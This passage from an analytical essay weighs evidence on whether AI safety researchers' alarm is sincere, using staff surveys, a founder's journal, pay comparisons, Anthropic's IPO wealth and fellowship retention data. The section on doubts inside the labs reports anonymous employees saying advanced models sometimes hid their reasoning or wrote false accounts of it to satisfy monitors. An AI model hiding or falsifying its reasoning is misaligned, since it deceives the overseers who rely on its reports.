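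Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so the worry could come before the knowledge. Safety researchers knew slightly less about standard machine learning, and a sceptic could say that this explains their alarm.

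A small experiment within the survey tested whether reading changes minds. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts: a piece by Stuart Russell on AI alignment, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic forecast of the near future, an older warning about technology in general, or, for comparison, a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. If a community does convert its newcomers, it probably does so over months of reading and conversation, which a five-minute extract can't reproduce.

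Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people contacted replied, and people with strong feelings about AI risk may have been more likely to do so. Even so, the survey is evidence that some people who aren't paid to work on AI risk take catastrophe seriously. It is weaker evidence of safety researchers' sincerity, because they hold a much stronger version of the belief and have more to gain from it.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

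In August 2026, Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs.

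These answers suggest that Anthropic's employees believe AI will soon be extremely capable, which makes it less likely that executives are making grand promises their engineers know to be false. But the employees were answering their own employer three months before it sold shares to the public, and those who owned shares had a reason to think well of the product.

One finding suggests that the staff were not just promoting AI. Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. Employees who wanted to make AI look good could have predicted that it would do most of their work without raising unemployment. According to the Korean summary, the researchers concluded that the two groups reason alike about the labour market but have different experience of what AI can do. Among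 those who used AI at work, 59% of staff said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public.

The survey doesn't show why employees joined. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and once there they use AI all day among colleagues who expect the same. The belief could also support opposite motives. Someone who thinks AI will do most of her job by 2030 might want to earn a lot of money in the few years she has left or, if she is afraid of what AI might do, to use that time to make it safer. The published findings cover work and the economy rather than danger, and they don't separate safety researchers from other staff.

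Expecting powerful AI is also different from fearing it. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center said her organisation's surveys had found AI experts far more optimistic about the technology than the American public. Safety researchers who expect a catastrophe therefore disagree with most of their profession, so professional conformity is unlikely to explain their fear, although they may still be conforming to a smaller circle of friends.

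### Founders' private writing

If alarm about AI were only advertising, the people who raise it in public should be calmer in private, where they have no reason to pretend. Few researchers' diaries are available, but a lawsuit made part of one executive's journal public.

Elon Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. His lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal and quoted passages from it in court. In January 2026 OpenAI replied with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out*. Both sides chose the passages that helped them, so the extracts are a poor guide to what Brockman usually wrote about.

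In September 2017, Brockman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, had a call about how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of company. According to Brockman's notes, Sutskever suggested a new entity bound to a mission, and offered the wording "mission is to minimize ex [existential] risk by building friendly AGI". He was speaking to two colleagues, years before ChatGPT, and had no customers to impress.

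Sutskever might have chosen his words to please Musk, a donor who was on the call, feared AI himself, and, according to Brockman's later notes, was providing about 70% of the cash. The remark is still better evidence than a press release, because Musk knew the company well and was probably harder to fool than the public. On the same call, Musk said they had to "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". That shows concern for appearances, but people who believe in a cause usually care about its reputation too.

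In a private journal entry of 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever wanted Musk out. He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a company three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers used these lines as evidence that the founders hid their plans. OpenAI says they show two people refusing to make a promise they might break.

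On either reading, Brockman cared about honesty and also about money and control. In the published parts of that entry, he worries about fundraising and rivals and looks forward to outperforming Musk, but he doesn't mention extinction. That is only slight evidence that he wasn't worried about it, since an entry about raising money would mostly be about money whatever he believed.

The journal also contains a version of the test for costly signals. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, had asked how a nonprofit could raise billions when Musk would not risk his own fortune or give up on Mars. The next line is a question about why he wouldn't, "if he really thinks that AGI is gonna happen first" and change everything. This is a good question about Musk's commitment, but he could have been sincerely afraid of AI and still have cared more about Mars. OpenAI says he wanted $80 billion to build a city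 there.

The trial didn't settle what the founders had intended. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an advisory jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims. All the writing concerns executives, of whom Sutskever is the closest to an ordinary researcher. A diary can also expose someone who lies to other people but not someone who has deceived himself, because he will write down the same false belief that he tells everyone else.

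### Doubts inside the labs

Employees' private doubts are harder to find. The closest thing is a November 2026 Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

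One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Others said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff who knew the possible consequences of releasing the models said they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Several employees thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

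Unlike Brockman, who wrote in a private journal, these people expected a journalist to publish what they said. But she didn't name them, so they couldn't use their statements to become famous, win a grant or impress a future employer. That removes most of the rewards that critics think people get for raising alarm. The sources also risked dismissal for leaking. Anthropic had sold shares to the public five days earlier, and an employee with shares would lose money if investors decided that the company could never sell its best models.

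Employees could still talk to a reporter for selfish reasons. Some might want outside pressure after losing an argument inside the company, and others might resent a manager. Their comments are harder to explain as advertising, because a company that wanted to boast of dangerous models would not want its staff to add that its executives were out of touch. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even when that was expensive, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

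The sources' complaints about executives went further than most public statements, but their view of the danger was close to what senior staff had said openly. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The unnamed employees sounded more worried than their bosses, when they should have sounded more relaxed if the public alarm were an act. This is moderately good evidence that at least some of the alarm is sincere.

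The article doesn't show how many employees share this view. People who are content with their company seldom contact reporters, and some of the sources worked outside the two firms. Two dozen people are also a small fraction of the thousands whom the companies employ, and the article doesn't specify how many of them worked on safety. A survey could answer the question far better. Anthropic has already surveyed 1,334 of its staff about how they thought AI would affect their jobs, and it could ask the same people, anonymously, whether they would release its next model.

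## What they could earn in other careers

A low-paid job in AI safety is a costly signal only if the researcher could have earned more elsewhere. Her forgone pay is what she could have earned in the best alternative job, minus what she earns.

### How to calculate it

For each year in the job, subtract her actual pay from what the best alternative would have paid, then add up the years:

forgone pay = (A₁ − P₁) + (A₂ − P₂) + … + (Aₙ − Pₙ)

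A₁ is the alternative job's pay in the first year, P₁ is her actual pay that year, and n is the number of years she stays. The total is negative if she earns more than she would have elsewhere.

A researcher's pay includes any company shares she receives, which may make her rich or become worthless. The shares count at the value people expected them to have when she joined, because she could not have known more than that when she decided. For example, shares with a one in ten chance of being worth $5 million, and otherwise worth nothing, count as $500,000, whatever they are later worth.

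Tax makes the real sacrifice smaller, since governments take a larger part of a higher salary.

### What employers pay

Frontier labs publish salary ranges in their job advertisements, so readers can compare pay for safety and capabilities work at the same company. For Anthropic, the relevant 2026 advertisements are *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* for safety and *Research Engineer, Pretraining* for capabilities. For OpenAI, they include *Researcher, Misalignment Research* and *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* for safety, and *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* for capabilities. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) gives the range for Anthropic's staff software engineers, who are senior programmers.

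The nonprofit figure is for the MATS residency in 2026. The government, university, software and trading figures date from 2025, so pay in those jobs has probably risen a little.

| Employer and job | Yearly pay before extras | Extras |
|---|---|---|
| US university, postdoctoral researcher (national health institutes' scale) | about $62,000–$76,000 | Few |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical researcher | £65,000–£145,000 | Government pension |
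| MATS residency, independent safety researcher | $155,000–$285,000 | No shares |
| Google, staff software engineer | $197,000–$291,000 | Bonus and shares |
| Jane Street (trading firm), new quantitative researcher | $300,000 | Bonus |
| OpenAI, misalignment research (safety) | $295,000–$445,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI, agent safety (safety) | $380,000–$500,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI, agent post-training (capabilities) | $295,000–$445,000 | Shares and possible bonus |
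| Anthropic, staff software engineer | $320,000–$405,000 | Shares |
| Anthropic, alignment science (safety) | $350,000–$500,000 | Shares |
| Anthropic, pretraining (capabilities) | $350,000–$850,000 | Shares |

The best-paid MATS resident earns less than the lowest salary in any of these lab advertisements, and the lab also offers shares. Safety researchers whom a lab would have hired therefore often give up a lot of money by working outside the labs.

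At OpenAI, safety work pays at least as well as capabilities work. The salary range is the same for misalignment research, agent post-training, and *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, a job on the team behind OpenAI's reasoning models. The agent safety job pays more than all three. It doesn't require previous safety experience, and OpenAI welcomes applicants who have only recently decided that the subject matters, so an engineer who builds models could move into it for a higher salary without having worried about AI before.

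Anthropic's safety and capabilities jobs start at the same salary, but the top of the pretraining range is $350,000 higher. Anthropic has also offered up to $850,000 for another capabilities job. Ryan Kidd's statement that safety staff at the labs earn the same as their colleagues may therefore not be true of the most senior people at Anthropic. Part of the gap could reflect qualifications, since Anthropic asks for a master's degree or doctorate for the pretraining job but accepts a bachelor's for the alignment one.

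The ranges also change too often to rely on heavily. *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, Anthropic's 2024 advertisement for the safety job, had a range of $280,000 to $600,000. In January 2026 Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 for the same job, and by the end of June the range was $350,000 to $500,000, according to Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026).

None of the advertisements gives the size of the share grant, which can be worth far more than the salary. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether safety researchers receive smaller grants than the people who train models.

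### An engineer who joins a nonprofit

Suppose an engineer turns down a job as a staff software engineer at Anthropic to take a MATS residency. The Anthropic job pays $362,500 and the residency pays $220,000, each the middle of its range. If she spends four years in the residency and similar nonprofit work at the same pay, she gives up $142,500 a year in salary alone, or $570,000 in total.

The lab would also have given her shares. If she expected them to be worth $300,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, her forgone pay rises to $442,500 a year, or $1.77 million over four years. Most of that is shares, so this estimate depends mainly on what she thought the company would be worth.

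It depends just as much on what else she could have done. The nonprofit job is the same in every row of this table.

| Best alternative job | Alternative pay a year | Forgone pay over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Lab engineer, with shares | $662,500 | $1,770,000 |
| Lab engineer, salary only | $362,500 | $570,000 |
| Trading firm, salary only | $300,000 | $320,000 |
| Large software company, salary only | $244,000 | $96,000 |
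| Postdoctoral researcher | $62,000 | −$632,000 |

The trading and software figures are too low, because bonuses and shares make up much of the pay in those jobs. A good year at a trading firm could pay more than the lab job. The rough size of the pay differences is still clear. An engineer with a lab offer may give up more than a million dollars to work at a nonprofit. A colleague there who came from academia may have more than tripled her income.

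### An engineer who joins a lab's safety team

An engineer choosing between teams at OpenAI that would give him the same number of shares gives up no pay by choosing misalignment research over agent post-training. If he chooses agent safety over agent post-training, and OpenAI would pay him the middle of the range in either job, he earns $70,000 more a year, or $280,000 more over four years.

At Anthropic, the pay that researchers give up by choosing alignment over pretraining rises with seniority. A new hire on the lowest salary gives up nothing. A researcher in the middle of both salary ranges gives up $175,000 a year, or $700,000 over four years, and one at the top gives up $1.4 million over four years. These figures apply only to someone who would be at the same point in both ranges, and a brilliant alignment researcher might be an ordinary pretraining engineer.

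Most people on a lab's safety team probably gave up little pay by choosing that team, so the choice is weak evidence of conviction. It isn't evidence against their conviction either, because sincere people also want to be paid.

### What the calculation leaves out

Many safety researchers could not have gotten the better-paid job at a lab. Fore reports that these jobs are so hard to get that some applicants spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. If a lab had rejected our engineer before she joined the nonprofit, she did not give up that lab's salary by joining. Outsiders seldom know about such rejections, and people who describe their careers as a sacrifice have little reason to mention them.

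An average can also be misleading. If half the engineers at a nonprofit could have joined a lab that offers shares and the other half could only have joined a software company, their average forgone pay, using the sums above, would be about $930,000, but none of them would have given up close to that amount. A written offer that someone declined is much better evidence of what they gave up than a comparison of job titles.

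A low-paid job can also be an investment. A few years of research at a nonprofit can make someone the kind of independent researcher that labs want to hire. Someone who earns $150,000 less a year for two years and then $300,000 more a year for five comes out ahead overall, although she would appear to have made a sacrifice if somebody looked only at her pay in the second year.

People also accept lower pay for work they enjoy. The economist Scott Stern compared the job offers individual biologists received and found that employers who let them do and publish science tended to offer lower salaries. In effect, the biologists were paying to be scientists, and presumably not all of them did so for altruistic reasons. AI safety offers hard problems, clever colleagues and, in some circles, much admiration. A mathematician bored by trading might take a $300,000 pay cut to work in AI safety even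 if she thought AI was harmless.

Interesting work has no market price, so we can't subtract its value from the pay a researcher gives up, but we can ask whether she could have had an equally interesting job that paid more. Research on making AI models more capable is often as absorbing as safety research and brings at least as much prestige in the wider profession. If a nonprofit researcher could have done that instead, enjoyment of the work explains less of her willingness to accept lower pay.

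Others would have become academics. Joe Carlsmith once wanted a career in philosophy, and a grantmaker or a lab may pay someone like him much better than a university would. Forgone pay is a poor test of such a person's motives, because their income would have risen whether they joined out of fear for humanity or for the salary.

How much a pay cut matters also depends on a person's circumstances. An engineer living on $220,000 instead of $660,000 gives up a lot of money but is still much richer than most Americans. Losing $50,000 may be a greater sacrifice for a researcher with children and no savings.

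### The fortunes at Anthropic

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its employees' shares and options were worth about $232 billion at the offer price of $83. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that this was roughly $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees. That is about 25 times the $1.77 million that the nonprofit engineer gave up.

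EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates the value of employees' equity from the company's prospectus. Employees had options on 1.77 billion shares, and Anthropic had promised them another 1.03 billion as restricted stock units, which become shares once the holder has worked at the company for long enough. At $83 each, these 2.8 billion shares are worth $232.5 billion, before tax and the $5.2 billion it would cost employees to exercise their options. The total excludes any shares they already owned.

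Some reported totals were larger. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) gives $433 billion, a total that includes the seven founders, each worth about $20 billion, and uses the first day's closing price of $97.17.

Much of the $232 billion was not yet available to spend. Employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reported its 2026 earnings. The restricted stock units, worth $85 billion at the offer price, still depended on their holders staying with the company.

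### Why the average misleads

A few hundred early employees pull the average up. Not counting the founders, the investment firm Hill estimated that 598 employees, or 11% of the staff, had at least $100 million each and at least $60 billion between them. CNBC estimated that there were 400 or more such employees.

Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that Hill also estimated that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million. If so, at least 2,500 had less than that, which is under a quarter of the $44 million average. The median employee probably had little more than $10 million. That is still an enormous sum, but very few employees had about $44 million.

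Early employees did better because they received their shares when the company was worth much less. Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 in 2023, Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* at the time, so about 5,000 of the present 5,300 must have arrived later. The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* gives estimates by year of hiring: more than $100 million for 2023, $100 million to $150 million for 2024, and $10 million to $35 million since then. It attributes these only to "most experts", and the last range is probably too high, because Hill puts nearly half the staff below $10 million and this range would leave almost nobody there.

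The prospectus doesn't show how the shares are divided among employees, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the money belongs to safety researchers, or whether they made more or less than the people who train and sell the models.

### What a fortune says about the person who has it

In 2021, Anthropic was a new company with nothing to sell. Most start-ups fail, and their shares usually end up worthless. Someone who joined Anthropic that year may now have more than $100 million, but this does not show that she joined for the money.

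The price of the options gives some idea of how little people expected. An option lets an employee buy a share later at a fixed price, normally the share's estimated value on the day she receives the option. The average price for Anthropic's employees was $2.91. Someone with 100,000 options at that price could buy her shares for $291,000 and sell them at the offer price for $8.3 million, a profit of about $8 million. But on the day she received the options, those shares were worth only $291,000. An estimate of forgone pay should value the options at no more than that, unless she had good reason to expect the company to do much better than its own valuation implied.

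Some early employees may have had reason to expect to get rich. If they were convinced in 2021 that AI would soon transform the world, that belief could have made them want to work on safety and also hope that shares in a leading AI company would become very valuable. We therefore can't rule out money as a motive for people who joined in 2021, but the size of their fortunes today is no evidence for it, because they would be just as rich if they had joined purely out of concern for humanity.

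The money people missed out on by declining a job is also a poor measure of their commitment, because they didn't know how much the job would turn out to be worth. A researcher who turned Anthropic down in 2021 to work at a nonprofit may have missed out on $100 million, but that doesn't show she was more committed than someone who turned down a start-up that later failed.

Recent recruits, by contrast, probably stand to earn far more than they would in other careers, whatever their reasons for joining. By August 2026, newspapers were writing about a possible $2 trillion valuation, so anyone who joined that month knew that the shares could be worth a lot. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that some new employees come for the money, and the company's culture interview now touches on the subject.

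The current value of an early employee's stock is the right one to use when judging why she is still at Anthropic, because she may have restricted stock units worth millions that she would lose by leaving.

### Meta's offers

In summer 2025 Meta set out to build a new AI team and offered some researchers far more than any advertised salary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and several OpenAI researchers moved to Meta within weeks.

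Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles* relays reports that Meta also made several Anthropic employees offers worth tens of millions of dollars. Amodei refused to match the offers, telling staff that it would be unfair to reward a few individuals because Meta had happened to pick them. Many reportedly stayed anyway.

Turning down a real offer from Meta could be excellent evidence of conviction, because it shows that the person could have had the better-paid job. But the reports don't name anyone who refused, give the number of people who received offers, or say whether any of them worked on safety. "Many stayed" could mean that 12 out of 50 people refused, or 40.

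The people named in public reports of refusals were people who build AI models. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned down a package from Meta that might have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta disputed the figure. He joined Meta that October. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, reportedly refused about $125 million and then accepted about $250 million. A first refusal can be part of a negotiation, so it helps to check where the person was working a year later.

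Anthropic's employees also had a financial reason to stay. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion when it went public, although the price of each share rose by a smaller multiple because the company had issued new ones. Suppose Meta offered a researcher $10 million a year for four years, and she was earning $4 million a year at Anthropic, nearly all of it in shares at their 2025 value. By refusing, she gave up $24 million. If the shares then rose tenfold, she ended up far richer than if she had accepted. Whether her refusal was a sacrifice or a shrewd investment depends on whether she had expected the rise.

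She might have had other reasons for staying. Eastern Eye notes that researchers also choose employers for their computing power, their influence over the most advanced models and the freedom to pursue ambitious projects. Some may have disliked Meta or wanted to keep working with their friends.

Amodei's staff were also choosing between two companies that build frontier models. An engineer who trains Claude and refuses to train Meta's models may be loyal to Anthropic without being especially worried about AI. A safety researcher who turned down millions from Meta to join a nonprofit, which has no equity to offer, would be better evidence of concern about AI, but the public accounts of these offers don't mention one.

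## Where they are hired and whether they stay

Few AI safety researchers get an offer from Meta, but most change jobs at some point. If money brought them to the field, we would expect many to leave for capabilities work or an ordinary software company whenever those pay more. We would expect most to stay if they joined out of conviction or if their friends keep them in the field. The published records come almost entirely from fellowships, especially MATS, so they cover people in the first few years of their careers and omit those who went straight to a lab.

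### MATS's 2024 survey

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. MATS reports that 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control (limiting the harm an AI system can do even if its goals are wrong), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

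MATS originally reported that 7% of its alumni worked on capabilities. This figure was based on five people, but two of them had not finished the programme by the cut-off date and should not have been included. Another two first replied in September 2024, too late for the statistics, which left one. Including the two late replies would have given 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS decided against this because several other alumni had also replied late, and counting only those in capabilities would have exaggerated their share. That was the right decision, but with only one person counted, one more or one fewer would change the percentage a lot.

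Independent researchers have no company shares and often live on short grants, so any who could have had a well-paid job gave up a lot. But people may also call themselves independent when they are between jobs. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and had found short-term grants too stressful to live on.

When MATS also asked alumni about money, 30% said they would have attended without any stipend, which in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month. This suggests the stipend was not what attracted them, although they answered after MATS had already helped their careers, and ambitious people take unpaid internships in many fields. Some alumni had mixed motives. One who was about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic wanted to contribute to useful alignment work, but also to build "career capital, savings, etc."

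### Alumni who did not reply

If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 in all. We know that 56 of the 72 worked on safety, but we know almost nothing about the other 85. Either none of them worked on safety or all of them did, or the truth lies somewhere between:

lowest possible share = 46% × 78% = 36%

highest possible share = 36% + 54% = 90%

The survey is therefore consistent with anywhere from 36% to 90% of alumni working on safety. Three alumni, including the two who replied late, chose capabilities as their answer, so the share working on capabilities is at least 2%, but it could in principle be above 50%.

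Neither extreme is likely. People are probably more willing to answer a programme's survey if they have the kind of job it prepared them for, so the true share working in safety is probably below 78%. But busy researchers at the labs may also have ignored the email, which would have lowered the survey's figure.

MATS could narrow the range without reaching everyone. As a hypothetical example, if it picked 30 of the 85 at random, found all of them, and learned that 18 worked on safety, the best estimate for all alumni would be 68%, with a margin of about 8 points either way. The 30 would have to be chosen at random because the alumni who are easiest to find are the ones still publishing AI safety papers. It would also help to check everyone at the same point, such as two years after they finished, and to define safety work before looking anyone up.

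Even a complete count would not show why people stayed. Kidd has discussed the case for a randomised trial, in which MATS would choose among applicants by lottery and compare the winners with the losers 6 to 18 months later. He was interested in how much good MATS does, but the trial would also provide evidence about motives. If the losers were just as likely to end up in safety, something they had before they applied, such as conviction, must have led them there. If the winners stayed far more often, the programme would be much of the reason. This could be because new friends had strengthened the winners' beliefs, or only because MATS had made them easier to employ.

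One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that without the connections and the "competent and caring community" at MATS, they probably would not be as committed to a career in AI safety. Another came away feeling that they did not belong in that community, and lost some of their interest in the field.

### MATS's later figures

When it advertised its ninth programme in 2025, MATS stated that 80% of alumni who had graduated before that year were working on AI safety or security. It counted more than 200 alumni at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Redwood Research. It also stated that 10% had co-founded safety or security start-ups that were still active, though this group may overlap with the 80%. MATS again gave a figure of about 80% in its advertisement for summer 2026.

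Both statements come from recruitment posts that don't explain how MATS got the 80% figure. After the 2024 survey, MATS told a reader that it was checking where each graduate had ended up, since this information is usually public. If the 80% comes from that search, it is much better evidence than the survey, because the search would include alumni who didn't respond to the survey.

Ryan Kidd has also said that, in MATS's long-run career data, alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by 8 to 1. If 80% work in safety, then about 10% work in capabilities and 10% work elsewhere. Among respondents to the 2024 survey, the ratio was 56 to 1, or 35 to 1 without the independent researchers. The ratios may differ because alumni in capabilities were less likely to answer, because some alumni moved to capabilities later, or because MATS changed how it classified jobs.

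Kidd's ratio is the more believable of the two because it makes his programme look worse. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that most fellows are there for money, since capabilities work at Anthropic can pay far more than safety work, and nine out of ten alumni aren't doing capabilities work anywhere. But we don't know how many of them could have got such a job, and alumni rejected by the pretraining team also count as having stayed in safety.

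A more recent survey is less useful because its published results are inconsistent. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered questions about their careers, and an online analysis by MATS covers 106 of them. In its table, between 83% and 100% of respondents from each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation, but the summary below the table gives the figure as "50–80%+".

The table also shows 50% to 100% of each cohort working at frontier labs, or about 81% of all respondents. That is hard to believe, since the highest estimate for the whole field is slightly above 25%. In the latest cohort, all 18 respondents reportedly worked at frontier labs and 17 of them at AI safety organisations, so the categories must overlap or the answers were misclassified. The analysis also warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. Given these problems, its employment figures are too unreliable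 to use.

### Fellows on LinkedIn

For *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, ERA, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Pivotal. About 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

Clay found people who had listed a fellowship on LinkedIn, who he thinks make up a third to a half of all alumni. He used AI tools to extract their job histories, then judged for himself, without a formal definition, whether each person worked in AI safety. He describes the results as a rough indication.

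If Clay is right about the proportion of alumni he found, the true share in safety could be anywhere from 27% to 93%. For example, he found 218 of the 446 alumni MATS claimed. A reader suggested that people who leave the field may delete MATS from their profiles because new employers have never heard of it, which would make Clay's 80% figure too high. The reader also thought some senior safety researchers might remove it to avoid messages from strangers, which would make the figure too low, but considered this less likely.

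Another reader asked Clay how many fellows were now helping frontier labs build more powerful models. He estimated that 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside explicitly safety-focused teams. Some of them may work on security, policy or ordinary software rather than on making models more capable. The estimate is lower than the 10% that Kidd's ratio implies, but it doesn't contradict that ratio because it leaves out anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller company.

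MATS and Clay both estimate that about 80% of fellows stay in the field. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but a third of Clay's profiles came from MATS, and people who have left the field are probably harder to find by either method. A reasonable guess is that most fellows stay for at least the first few years, but that the true share is somewhat below 80%.

High retention is consistent with fellows acting on conviction, but also with a community keeping them committed. Programmes also choose people who were already heading for the field. Kidd says that MATS tries to speed up researchers' careers more than to convert people, and that some applicants already have AI safety experience. Retention may therefore be high mainly because MATS picks people who were going to stay.

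### What a job title hides

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". People often compare capabilities research to building a faster engine for a plane and safety research to steering it. Kidd said that when passengers trust a plane to land where they want, more of them board, and someone then pays for a faster engine. An employee who makes a model follow instructions more reliably might be classed as a safety researcher in one survey and a capabilities researcher in another for the same work.

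The job categories in MATS's 2024 alumni survey are blurred, especially capabilities. Three alumni chose that category, including two who replied late, and MATS published their job descriptions. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, another described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third worked with start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Only the first job is clearly capabilities work. MATS said that people on the labs' safety teams had usually ticked alignment or control, and that some had ticked capabilities as well.

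Labs also divide safety work between research staff, who test new ideas, and implementation staff, who build the successful ones into products. Few job titles show this division. According to MATS, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, implementation staff have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Labs tend to fill these jobs with engineers they already employ, so someone can join a safety team because a manager needed a good engineer. A researcher who moves to implementation might seem to have left safety for product work.

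The subject of someone's research can be more informative than their job title about why they joined a lab. Researchers often say they joined because they need access to the best models. Kidd thinks this is largely untrue of interpretability, because researchers can do excellent work on freely available models that are a little behind, but he thinks studying how weaker models can supervise stronger ones requires models closer to the frontier. So the need for access better explains why a supervision researcher would join Anthropic than why an interpretability researcher would. The interpretability researcher may have other good reasons, such as colleagues or computing power, but salary is more likely to be part of the explanation.

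People may also move into capabilities work because they sincerely believe the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. To judge such a move, we would need to know what the person believed about that company beforehand, which alumni surveys don't usually cover.

### Leaving for lack of a job

People also leave AI safety because they can't find jobs in it. The best evidence comes from a MATS follow-up with 18 of the 36 fellows who stayed on for a four-month extension in 2024 to finish their research. About five months later, eleven were working on AI safety full-time, four were doing some work related to it, and three had no job.

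Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. One fellow did join a lab, but in a technical job outside safety. The lab may have had no safety job to offer, so the move does not necessarily mean that this person left safety research for the money.

Towards the end of the extension, 16 fellows described what worried them about their careers. At least 60% worried about whether they had enough technical experience, and a similar share worried about how few jobs there were. Between 30% and 50% wondered whether research suited them, but no more than 30% doubted their motivation. A few were thinking about working on other causes or earning money to donate, and some wondered whether alignment was unsolvable. Those few might leave because they had changed their minds, but the others still wanted to work on AI safety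 and were afraid they wouldn't be able to.

Kidd estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff, and he thinks its size makes rejection especially hard on applicants. Someone Google rejects can apply to another large technology company, but AI safety has few other places to apply. He thinks many rejected applicants would do best to build their skills through a computer science doctorate or an ordinary technology job, which he admits is "deeply unsatisfying" for people who expect human-level AI soon. Anyone who follows this advice will be missing from the field's statistics for several years, whatever they believe.

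One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey had become a postdoc on unrelated topics but still thought about alignment in their spare time. This person would count as having left the field if researchers were classified by employer. However, someone who keeps working on a problem unpaid is probably more committed to it than someone who stays because a lab pays well.

Some fellows cope with the shortage by doing another fellowship. Clay found that 11% of the people in his dataset had done one after the programme he was tracking, and the figure for ERA was 20%. A second fellowship might show persistence, but one reader wondered how many people did one mainly because they needed the funding. A permanent job would probably have been better for most of them.

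Scarcity also limits what we can learn from people who stay. A fellow with good contacts and a published paper may get her best offer in AI safety, even if she has stopped worrying about catastrophe. We could learn the most from people who had offers both inside and outside the field, but the published figures don't separate them from everyone else.

### What employers look for

The hiring managers MATS interviewed relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew, ahead of qualifications, interviews and even publications. They found ordinary academic references of little use because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

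Employers have become careful about hiring because senior researchers who could supervise a newcomer are scarce. Some employers thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Others preferred a four-week work trial, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

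In technical research, employers mainly want people who can quickly run experiments on questions that others have already chosen. They also value research taste (the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing), which is the hardest skill to teach. The employers expected AI to reduce their need for junior technical staff within two to five years, because junior engineers often accept poor code written by an AI system, while experienced ones notice it. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who can invent new lines of research to become more valuable.

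Employers filling policy jobs complained that many technically strong candidates didn't understand how government works. They wanted people who could explain technical subjects to outsiders, get on with opponents and accept partial victories. Extreme conviction could be a disadvantage, since someone who believes that anything short of a worldwide halt will end in disaster may find it hard to spend a year negotiating a reporting requirement.

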